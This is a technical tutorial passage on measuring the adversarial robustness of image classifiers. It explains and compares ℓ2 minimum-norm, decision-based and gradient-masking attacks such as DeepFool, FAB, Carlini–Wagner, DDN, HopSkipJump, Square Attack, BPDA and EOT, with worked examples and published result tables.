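Suppose an image has two pixels and two rival classes, and w is the gradient of a rival's logit minus the correct class's logit. Rival A trails the correct class by 2, with w = (3, 4), and rival B trails by 1, with w = (1, 0). The distance to the decision boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B, so DeepFool steps toward A. Its step is (2/25) × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4 and closes A's gap by raising its logit relative to the correct one by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. PGD on the margin loss would have raised B's logit first because it is higher than A's.

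On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image, while the older attack that Szegedy and colleagues used took more than seven seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

Each DeepFool step is the shortest from the current image to the linearised boundary, but the method doesn't minimise the total perturbation. For example, suppose the first step takes the perturbation from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0), and the linearised boundary there is the horizontal line at height 0.3. DeepFool then moves straight up to (0.4, 0.3) and stops with a perturbation of length 0.5, although the point (0, 0.3) on the same line is only 0.3 from the original image.

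### FAB adds a pull towards the original

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein keeps DeepFool's linearisation and corrects this weakness. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose the nearest linearised boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the point of that boundary inside the box [0,1]^d that is closest to the current image xᵗ, and the one closest to the original x. Call the two displacements δᵗ and δ⁰.
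3. Mix the two, with a weight that depends on their lengths:

$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\frac{\|\delta^t\|_2}{\|\delta^t\|_2 + \|\delta^0\|_2},\ \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big((1-\alpha)(x^t + \eta\,\delta^t) + \alpha\,(x + \eta\,\delta^0)\big)$$

4. If the model errs on the result, save it if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back to the original and continue from there.

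On MNIST and CIFAR-10, α_max is 0.1 and η is 1.05, which carries the image slightly past the boundary. The weight α shrinks as the image nears the boundary. There, the linearisation is accurate close to xᵗ but less reliable near the distant original. After 100 rounds, the attack takes three more steps to search the line between the best adversarial example and the original for the exact point where it crosses the boundary.

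In the example above, both displacements are (0, 0.3), so α would be 0.5, but the cap reduces it to 0.1. The new perturbation is (0.36, 0.315), with length 0.48, and the backward move shortens it to (0.324, 0.284). If the boundary is that line, every further round reduces the first coordinate by at least 10%. After 20 more rounds, that coordinate is below 0.05, and the perturbation is close to the best one, (0, 0.3).

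FAB has no step size, and the scale of the logits does not affect it. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 also multiplies m_k and w_k by 1,000, so the factor cancels in both the distance m_k/‖w_k‖₂ and the step. It cancels in DeepFool too. FAB still has settings, such as η and α_max, which Croce and Hein changed to 1.3 and 0.05 for Restricted ImageNet.

Finding the nearest boundary requires a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's thousand classes. A targeted version moves toward the boundary with one other class, usually a high-scoring one, and needs only the gradient of one logit difference. It still succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Croce and Hein found this version almost always stronger than the untargeted one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always weaker on MNIST.

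### Carlini–Wagner balances distance against the margin

Carlini and Wagner turn the problem into a single function to minimise. In its untargeted form, where any wrong class will do, this is

$$\min_{\omega}\ \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\!\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x'),\ 0\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(\omega) + 1\big)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second equals the margin while the model classifies the input correctly, and zero once it misclassifies it. The tanh expression is their change of variables to enforce the box constraint, and a standard optimiser (Adam, in their code) searches over ω.

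The difficulty is the weight c. Suppose the margin starts at m and falls by G for each unit of distance. Having moved a distance t, the attacker faces a total of t² + c(m − Gt), which is smallest at t = cG/2. The boundary is at t = m/G, so the search stops short of it unless

$$c \ \ge\ \frac{2m}{G^2}$$

For rival A in the DeepFool example, m is 2 and G is 5, so c must be at least 0.16. On a linear model, every larger c gives the same answer. On a real network, a large c makes the optimiser's first steps greedy, because reducing the margin outweighs keeping the distance small. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values with 10,000 optimiser steps each. Their attack can also repeat the search from random starting points.

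The best value of the weight c varies widely. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST and was often higher for adversarially trained models. Under the formula, multiplying the logits by 1,000 also divides the required c by 1,000. The binary search can correct for this only if its range extends far enough.

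Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss terms, and cross-entropy gave the longest perturbations of those that always succeeded with the tanh method. Against randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, the average length was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit margin. They traced this to the gradient of the cross-entropy term, which averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight on this term large enough to start the search is then about half a million times too large near the boundary. Keeping pixels in range by clipping after every step, instead of using the tanh method, made less difference, giving an average of 3.41 with the logit margin.

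### DDN and FMN let the radius follow the search

Rony and colleagues designed decoupled direction and norm (DDN) to avoid the weight c. The attack resembles PGD, except that the radius ε changes after every step. It starts from the original image with ε = 1.

1. From the current image, take a normalised step of length α along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the image before the step was adversarial, multiply ε by 0.95. If not, multiply it by 1.05.
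3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε, then clip to the box.

The attack returns the shortest adversarial perturbation of the run. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 on a cosine schedule.

Suppose the current perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, and the model misclassifies the perturbed image. With α = 0.5 and a gradient pointing along the first pixel, the step leads to (1.1, 0.8), of length 1.36. Because the previous image was adversarial, the radius falls from 1 to 0.95, and rescaling gives (0.768, 0.559). If the model classifies this new image correctly, the next radius is 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. One success and one failure together shrink the radius by 0.25%, so the radius slowly decreases when the search alternates between the two sides of the decision boundary.

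The factor 0.95 suits a run of 100 steps, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, close to the smallest change an eight-bit image can represent. But starting with a radius of 1 wastes steps on a fragile model. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network errs at a distance of about 0.15, and shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.15 takes 37 successes. A smaller initial radius would leave more steps for refining the direction.

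Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the two older attacks on ordinarily trained networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset:

| Dataset | DeepFool, mean length | Carlini–Wagner, mean length | Gradients per image, Carlini–Wagner | DDN with 100 steps, mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.97 (75.4% success) | 1.40 | 54,007 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.180 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 0.380 | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 |

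DDN came within 5% of Carlini–Wagner on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, DDN took under ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took about 35 hours. DeepFool did surprisingly well on ImageNet, with a median perturbation length of 0.27 against 0.32 for DDN. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels per value, which may have hurt it, because a perturbation of length 0.3 spread over the 268,203 values of such an image changes each by much less than one level.

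DDN follows the cross-entropy gradient, as PGD usually does, so both can fail on the same very confident models. On such models, agreement between the two attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss is a small code change that makes DDN a more independent check.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) extends the idea of a moving radius to four norms. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack starts with no perturbation and an infinite radius. It then alternates between reducing the radius while the image is adversarial and moving the perturbation towards the adversarial region within that radius. Pintor found FMN clearly better than earlier attacks for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but only comparable with the best ones for ℓ2.

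### Starting on the wrong side of the boundary

The attacks so far usually start from the original image, and they may make no progress if the gradient there is useless. Two others start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move towards the original.

The linear-region attack of Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, works through the network's linear patches one at a time. It takes the nearest training images from several other classes and moves each along a straight line towards the original until it is just short of the boundary. It then samples a random point near the best adversarial example so far, identifies the patch containing that point, and solves

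$$\min_{z \in [0,1]^d} \|z - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad Az \le b$$

The inequalities Az ≤ b keep z inside the patch and require a rival class's logit to be at least as high as the correct one. Within a patch, this problem has a single minimum, and the solver has no step size to tune. The solver computes a lower bound on the distance as it runs, so it can abandon a patch as soon as the bound exceeds the best distance found so far. The attack checks 400 to 500 patches from each starting point.

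Croce and colleagues ran the attack on nine networks at five radii each. The accuracy under this attack was never more than five percentage points above the lowest accuracy that any attack reached. Under PGD, it was up to 50.4 points above the lowest, even with 10,000 restarts. But the attack is slow, works only on piecewise linear networks, and had been run only on networks with at most 2.8 million units.

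The Brendel–Bethge attack, which Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and colleagues published in 2019, also starts from a misclassified image but uses gradients. Once it reaches the boundary, it repeatedly finds the step, up to a given length, that brings the image closest to the original while keeping it on the linearised boundary and inside the box. The attack therefore moves towards the original along the boundary, where the logit difference is near zero and a softmax would not be saturated. The evaluator has to supply the misclassified starting image and choose the maximum step length.

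### What the attacks find on the same models

Croce and Hein measured the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that four of these attacks found:

| Model | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Linear-region | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, ℓ2-trained | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
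| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Apart from DeepFool, the attacks find perturbations whose lengths agree to within 5% on every model except the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. On that network, DeepFool's perturbations are more than four times as long as FAB's, and Carlini–Wagner's are 57% longer than FAB's.

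The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes Carlini–Wagner look stronger than it is. It left 46.8% accuracy on that network at radius 3. If it had found a perturbation for every image, the accuracies at the five radii would imply an average size of at least 2.1. The reported average is 1.76, so it must leave out images on which the attack failed. A median that counts failures as infinite would avoid this problem.

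DeepFool can miss smaller perturbations partly because it stops at the first error it finds, however far that is from the original input. Croce and Hein tested this on the same network, though under an ℓ∞ limit, by adding FAB's components to DeepFool one at a time. The pull towards the original input, the backward step and the restarts all lowered robust accuracy.

Carlini–Wagner's failure is harder to explain. Small gradients cannot be the whole reason, because DeepFool ignores the gradient's length and did worst. The thresholds in this network's filters are a likelier cause, since a search that starts at the original image gets no gradient for dark background pixels. The linear-region attack starts from another digit, where many of those pixels are already white. FAB crosses the boundary repeatedly, which may help in a similar way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

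Rony and colleagues attacked the same public network with different code. DeepFool's mean perturbation norm was 4.96, almost the same as before. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on every image, with a mean of 2.08, and DDN had a mean of 1.84. Taking the shortest of the three perturbations for each image lowered the mean only to 1.69. At radius 1.5, the three attacks together left 67.3% accuracy, while FAB left 12.2% on a smaller set of test images. Using several minimum-norm attacks can therefore still overestimate robustness if they all miss the same small perturbations.

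Croce and Hein also averaged robust accuracy over 30 cases, testing each of the six models in the table at five radii. The second and fourth columns of figures show the largest difference from the strongest attack in any one case.

| Attack | Average, all six models | Largest difference | Average without the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.10% | 91.4 | 49.18% | 44.0 |
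| Carlini–Wagner | 45.09% | 65.4 | 40.85% | 8.8 |
| PGD, 100 starts | 44.94% | 64.8 | 42.95% | 22.0 |
| Linear-region | 36.97% | 13.6 | 40.25% | 4.0 |
| FAB, 100 starts | 35.57% | 1.6 | 39.57% | 1.6 |

FAB's average is 9.4 points lower than PGD's, but about 70% of that advantage comes from one network, and without that network the difference is 3.4 points. FAB's largest difference from the best attack is more useful to an evaluator, because it shows that FAB was never far from the best attack on any of these models.

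The order reversed on Restricted ImageNet, where PGD left 31.75% accuracy on average over three models and FAB left 33.24%, with ten starts each. PGD was the strongest attack in 14 of 15 cases, though FAB was never more than 3.4 points behind. DeepFool left 45.69%. Croce and Hein did not run the linear-region attack there because it scales poorly to networks of that size, and they could not run Carlini–Wagner because of incompatible code.

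### A minimum-norm version of APGD

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack called APGD_min. It still takes projected steps and halves the step size, but it gives each image its own radius, which changes during the run. The first radius is the distance to the boundary, estimated from the gradient. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the length of the best perturbation so far; otherwise it grows. The changes to the radius get smaller during the run, and the step size changes in proportion to the radius. After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss.

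They then combined APGD_min with other minimum-norm attacks, choosing the combination on 17 models and testing it on 13 others. At the usual ℓ2 radii, each of the 13 models' accuracy under the combination was no higher than under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein had run on 49 published models. With a budget of 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack.

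The improvement depends on how the models were trained. None of the 13 models had been trained against ℓ2 attacks, and the largest drop, from 20.3% to 15.5%, was on an ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Four of the models used to choose the combination had been trained for ℓ2, and on those the combination came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack but never beat it. This fits the older results, in which attacks had little difficulty with ℓ2-trained models at the usual radius.

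Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation when comparing models. They would reject a new model if its curve after an attack that uses little computation is below an older model's curve after an attack that uses much more. More computation can only lower the new model's curve. But the older model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further. The comparison therefore shows which model did better against these attacks, but doesn't prove which is more robust.

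### Which attack to run

PGD or APGD is usually a better first choice than a minimum-norm attack for testing a claim at a single radius, especially on large images or a model trained for ℓ2 robustness. A minimum-norm attack uses much of its computation to shorten perturbations that are already inside the ball, which cannot change the result at that radius. If the claim covers only a few radii, the evaluator can stop the attack on an image once it finds an adversarial perturbation shorter than the smallest radius.

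A minimum-norm attack is more useful when the claim covers many radii, when the radius is larger than usual, or when the model was trained against a different norm. DDN with a margin loss quickly gives a first curve of accuracy against radius. FAB with at least ten starts is a stronger check, using the targeted version if there are many classes. On a small piecewise-linear network, the linear-region attack is worth the extra computation for images that the other attacks fail to break. DeepFool gives a rough idea of the distances involved, but a large DeepFool perturbation is poor evidence of robustness.

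The evaluator should combine the results of all attacks in one table that lists the shortest perturbation found for each image. This includes PGD's successes, recorded with the actual length of the perturbation instead of the nominal radius. Moving each adversarial example back towards the original by bisection often shortens the perturbation further and takes a few forward passes. The best examples end up almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a small rounding error can restore the correct answer, so the evaluator should save the exact image and run the model on it again.

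When the minimum-norm attack succeeds on an image that PGD missed, the length of the perturbation can also suggest why PGD failed. If PGD searched within radius 2 and the perturbation has length 1.95, PGD may have needed only a few more steps or starts. If the length is 1.1, PGD missed an adversarial example little more than halfway to the edge of its ball, and its gradients on that model are worth checking.

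## Checking when the gradient cannot be trusted

Almost every attack described so far follows an input gradient, so one fault in the gradient can defeat them all, and their agreement is then weak evidence of robustness. An evaluator can instead search using only the model's outputs, or work out what is wrong with the gradient and replace it. Searching without gradients takes less thought but far more queries (a query is one forward pass on one image).

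### Walking along the decision boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted class. It draws random images until the model misclassifies one, then moves that image towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

1. Draw a random direction and scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
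2. Take that step, then project the image back to its old distance from the original, so that it has moved only sideways.
3. If the model still errs, move a little towards the original and query the model again.
4. Keep the new image if the model errs on it. Otherwise return to the old one.

Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side, so the attack reduces δ when far fewer do and increases it when half or more do. It also shortens the inward step when that step fails too often, and stops when the step length is close to zero.

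On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of about 0.13, the same as DeepFool's and below Carlini–Wagner's 0.15. (These norms are converted from mean squared changes.) On MNIST it was 1.68, compared with 1.31 for Carlini–Wagner. Defensive distillation raised the MNIST median only to 1.81, although a single-step gradient attack failed completely on the distilled network.

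The attack is slow, however. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Brendel's attack takes random sideways steps, and a random direction in d dimensions has a cosine of about 1/√d with any particular direction. On CIFAR-10 this is 0.018, so nearly all of each sideways step is wasted.

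The walk can also miss the smallest adversarial perturbation. Ten runs on one image settled at two different perturbations of similar length. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that such a random walk has no convergence guarantee.

### Estimating a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards the steps that fail, although each of them carries information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use all of them. Let φ be +1 where the model errs and −1 where it is right. At a point xᵗ on the boundary, the attack draws B random directions u_b of length 1 and computes

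$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(x^t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Directions that lead into the misclassified region count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack takes a step of length ξ along v/‖v‖₂, shortening it until the model errs at the new point, and then uses binary search to return to the boundary along the line towards the original:

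$$x^{t+1} = a\,x + (1-a)\left(x^t + \xi\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\right)$$

Here a is the fraction of the way back at which the line meets the boundary.

The number of queries needed for a good direction depends on the dimension. If the boundary is flat, v has a component of about √(2/(πd)) perpendicular to it, plus sampling noise of length about 1/√B for B queries. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between v and the right direction is about 0.14 with 100 queries, 0.41 with 1,000 and 0.82 with 10,000. On ImageNet, it is only 0.07 with 1,000 queries. Even a cosine of 0.14 is eight times that of a random direction. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump finds smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack for the same number of queries, including on defended MNIST models. Twenty-five rounds with 1,000 samples each would use about 25,000 queries per image.

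*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by skipping the exact binary search. It compares two directions at the same approximate distance from the original, and if the model makes a mistake along only one of them, that direction is better. Saving queries matters most to an outsider who pays for each one, because an evaluator who owns the model can usually run the binary search.

Chen and colleagues prove that their update converges, but only when it uses the true gradient on a two-class model with a smooth boundary. It converges to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest adversarial example is such a point, but there may be many other such points further away.

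### Random squares and borrowed examples

*Square Attack* needs the model's scores, which show whether a change helped even when the predicted class stays the same. Like PGD, it searches within a fixed radius. The ℓ2 version starts by covering the image with a five-by-five grid of patterned tiles, scaled so that the whole perturbation has ℓ2 norm ε. It then repeatedly moves some of the perturbation to another part of the image.

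At each step, the attack picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length to add a pattern with a positive and a negative peak to the other. If the two windows don't overlap and hold perturbations of length 0.3 and 0.4, erasing one lets the other hold a perturbation of length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The attack keeps the change if the margin falls. The windows shrink on a fixed schedule over 10,000 queries, to a minimum of three pixels across. On CIFAR-10, if the first windows cover 10% of the image, they reach that minimum after 1,000 queries.

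Concentrating the change in a few pixels helps the attack get past threshold filters. A change that raises a three-by-three square of black pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.9, and the attack can make it in one step without using a gradient. Like PGD with a margin loss, the attack should be given the logits, because rounded softmax probabilities would hide the effect of most changes. The convergence proof in *Square Attack* covers a modified algorithm on a smooth function, and even then it shows only convergence to a point with zero gradient.

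In a transfer attack, the evaluator runs PGD on another model, the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the model under test. This takes one query per image, plus the computation needed to train and attack the substitute. It works because different networks often make the same mistakes. Athalye and colleagues noticed that transferred examples had lowered the accuracy of one ℓ∞ defence to 67%, while its designers' own attack, with full access to the model, had left it at 80%. More access can't make a competent attack weaker, so the designers' attack was faulty.

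A failed transfer attack is very weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute and the defended model may err on different inputs. Brendel and colleagues point out that training on adversarial examples from several other models defeats most transfer attacks. The most useful substitute is usually the defended model without the component that might be masking its gradients.

### What a gradient-free failure is worth

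Tramèr and Boneh ran gradient-based attacks and the Boundary Attack on the same MNIST networks, so their results show how often each kind fails. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 2. They ran PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts.

| Attacks used in training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
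| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Even on the undefended network, where the gradient is not masked, the Boundary Attack missed about a quarter of the images that at least one attack could break. On the ℓ2-trained network, it missed over a third. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and it should do slightly worse than PGD on a model that does not mask its gradients. When it clearly beats PGD, as in the last two rows, the gradient-based search has failed.

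The last row is for the network whose accuracy fell to about 52%. That figure counts an image as broken if any attack in any of the three norms succeeded, whether or not the attack used gradients. In ℓ2 alone, the combined attacks reduced accuracy to 56.0%, almost 20 points lower than PGD did.

Tramèr and Boneh found that this network had learned threshold filters like those in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which have thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.7. The network trained only on ℓ2 attacks seems to have become robust without masking its gradients.

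### Adding random noise

Another check takes less compute and uses no attack. The evaluator makes many noisy copies of an image by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, then records the share μ of copies that the model misclassifies.

Suppose first that the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points across the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The model errs when it exceeds D, so

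$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma), \qquad D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.25 and μ = 1%, D is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072 = 13.9, so a rare error under large random noise corresponds to a very small adversarial perturbation.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show that part of this holds for any boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that, among all regions containing a share μ of the noised images, a region with a flat boundary has the fewest noised images near it. For any model and any distance r, therefore,

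$$\Pr\big(\text{a noised image is within } r \text{ of an error}\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side equal to one half. In the example, at least half of the noised images lie within 0.58 of an image the model misclassifies, and at least 37% lie within 0.5. The bound still holds after clipping to [0,1], because clipping two images never moves them further apart.

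This applies to the noised images. The clean image is about 14 units from a typical noised image, and the theorem allows it to be much further than 0.58 from the nearest error. The 0.58 figure applies to the clean image only if the boundary is nearly flat.

On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models that Ford and colleagues tested, the flat-boundary formula gave, for most images, a distance close to the one at which PGD found an error. It was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where errors were further away than predicted. This matters because adversarially trained models are the ones people most want to check. The formula can also overestimate the distance. For one ImageNet photograph, it predicted an error at 0.246 based on one wrong class, but an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

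The check is still good at exposing defences that do nothing. Ford and colleagues added noise to the inputs of several ImageNet defences that others had already shown to rely on faulty gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None was more accurate under noise than an undefended model. At σ = 0.3, the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This may be because noise of that size lifts about one black pixel in six above a threshold of 0.3.

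Good accuracy under noise is much weaker evidence, since training on noisy images improves it directly. The sample also has to be large enough. With σ = 0.25, ten errors in 1,000 noised images are consistent with a μ between about 0.5% and 1.8%, or a distance between 0.52 and 0.65. Testing a claimed radius of 1 at the same σ requires measuring an error rate near Φ(−4), or 3 in 100,000. A larger σ makes errors easier to count, but if it is too large, people can't recognise the image either.

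### Three ways a defence spoils its gradient

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from how a defence is built rather than from what a network learned. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on it. They call gradients shattered when an operation such as rounding leaves them missing or wrong, stochastic when the defence is randomised, and vanishing or exploding when they pass through a very long computation, such as a loop that cleans the image before classification.

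The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence applies a preprocessing function g and then a classifier with loss L. The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces it with a smooth stand-in. If g changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can be the identity function, which gives

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

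To attack a defence that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. The errors can't produce a false success, because the image is still tested against the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became many times weaker or useless when a stand-in replaced the defence on the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

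Against randomness they use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over k random draws t₁, …, t_k of the defence:

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_j(x))$$

If the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the useful part and perpendicular to it, one draw has a cosine of 0.32 with the right direction. Averaging ten draws raises the cosine to 0.73, and averaging a hundred raises it to 0.96. An ℓ2 attack should average the gradients before normalising, because the average of normalised gradients is not the gradient of the average loss. Averaging k draws takes k times as many backward passes. Success also needs a stricter definition, because a random model may misclassify an image once by chance. For two of the random defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

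The table shows what these repairs did to four of the defences. Only the input transformations were tested in ℓ2.

| Defence | Norm | Repair | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels, with adversarial training | ℓ∞ | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | ℓ2 | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
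| Random resizing and padding | ℓ∞ | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image to a more probable one nearby | ℓ∞ | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

Averaging over a sample of the resizing defence's random choices was enough to attack it successfully, although its designers had dismissed an attack on more of those choices as computationally impossible. Thermometer encoding was less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because its designers had trained it against their own weak attack.

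A third remedy, for long computations, is reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the cleaning step leaves its outputs unchanged, and searches over z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the cleaning loop. Defense-GAN, the other defence tested in ℓ2, replaces an MNIST image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence is imperfect and altered them, so they used BPDA instead and broke the defence only partially, succeeding on 45% of the images.

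### A smooth model that still misled PGD

Reading the code for rounding, randomness and long loops does not always reveal gradient masking. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a masked model that has none of these. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients flow.

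With an ordinary 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy was 91% before any attack and 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. APGD and targeted FAB together reduced accuracy to 75%, Square Attack to 1%, and BPDA to 0%. BPDA was easy here because the front end barely changes the image, so the attacker could ignore it on the backward pass.

The masking got worse when Boytsov and colleagues used a classifier that had had some adversarial training. Accuracy was 92.4% under gradient-based attacks, including FAB, and 41.0% once Square Attack was added. Examples made on the classifier alone and transferred to the full model left 15.2%, so an evaluator who stopped at Square Attack might have mistaken 41.0% for the true figure.

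Randomness weakened Square Attack further. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles that pick one of three such models at random for every query. With ordinary classifiers, accuracy was 74% under Square Attack and 3% under BPDA. With adversarially trained ones, accuracy was 90.8% under the gradient-based attacks and Square Attack combined, but 18.2% under transfer attacks. Square Attack keeps a change only if the margin falls below the lowest value so far, and on a random model that value may have come from a lucky draw that no later change can beat. Averaging the margin over several queries should help, but they did not report trying it. It would require proportionally more queries.

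These results are all for ℓ∞, but the explanation does not depend on the norm. An ℓ2 attack on the same model would receive the same faulty gradients.

### When a stand-in beats the true gradient

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied defences that compress and restore an image before classification, again under ℓ∞ limits. For the neural compressors, it compared the true gradient, which could be computed, with two stand-ins on the backward pass: the identity function and a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. Hyperprior is a compressor trained to reproduce the image accurately. HiFiC and the version of CRDR shown here also add realistic detail. The table gives the accuracy of a 50-layer ImageNet classifier after ten steps of PGD.

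| Compressor | Limit | True gradient | Identity | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 4/255 | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 4/255 | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| HiFiC | 8/255 | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR | 4/255 | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |
| CRDR | 8/255 | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

For Hyperprior, the true gradient was useless, but both stand-ins revealed the defence's weakness. For the other two compressors, the true gradient worked best, and an evaluator who assumed gradient masking and ran only BPDA would have overestimated their robustness. The true gradient's advantage shrank from 12 points to 3 or less as the perturbation limit grew. At 16/255, the trained stand-in sometimes did better than the true gradient on CRDR. Räber and colleagues suggest that large perturbations take the image outside the range on which the compressor was trained, making its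 gradients less reliable.

They conclude that realistic compressors such as CRDR are harder to attack for reasons other than masking. That may be right, but ten steps are too few to settle it. On a sample of 5,000 images at 4/255, attacking with the true gradient reduced CRDR's accuracy to 36.10% after ten steps and 19.22% after 400. They did not run the stand-ins for 400 steps, so the ranking in the table could change with longer attacks.

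Their best and simplest diagnostic was to replace Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and run the 400-step attack again. Accuracy at 4/255 was 79.22%, against 78.92% with the true gradient, so the gradient had contributed almost nothing. The same control is easy to run in ℓ2. At every step, the evaluator draws a random direction and scales it to length α, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. If PGD does no better than this random attack, the evaluator should try a stand-in for the gradient before trusting the result.

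## Choosing an implementation and combining attacks

No attack described so far is the strongest on every model, so an evaluator should run several and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds on it. In this invented example, two equally strong attacks run on ten images that the model classifies correctly:

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
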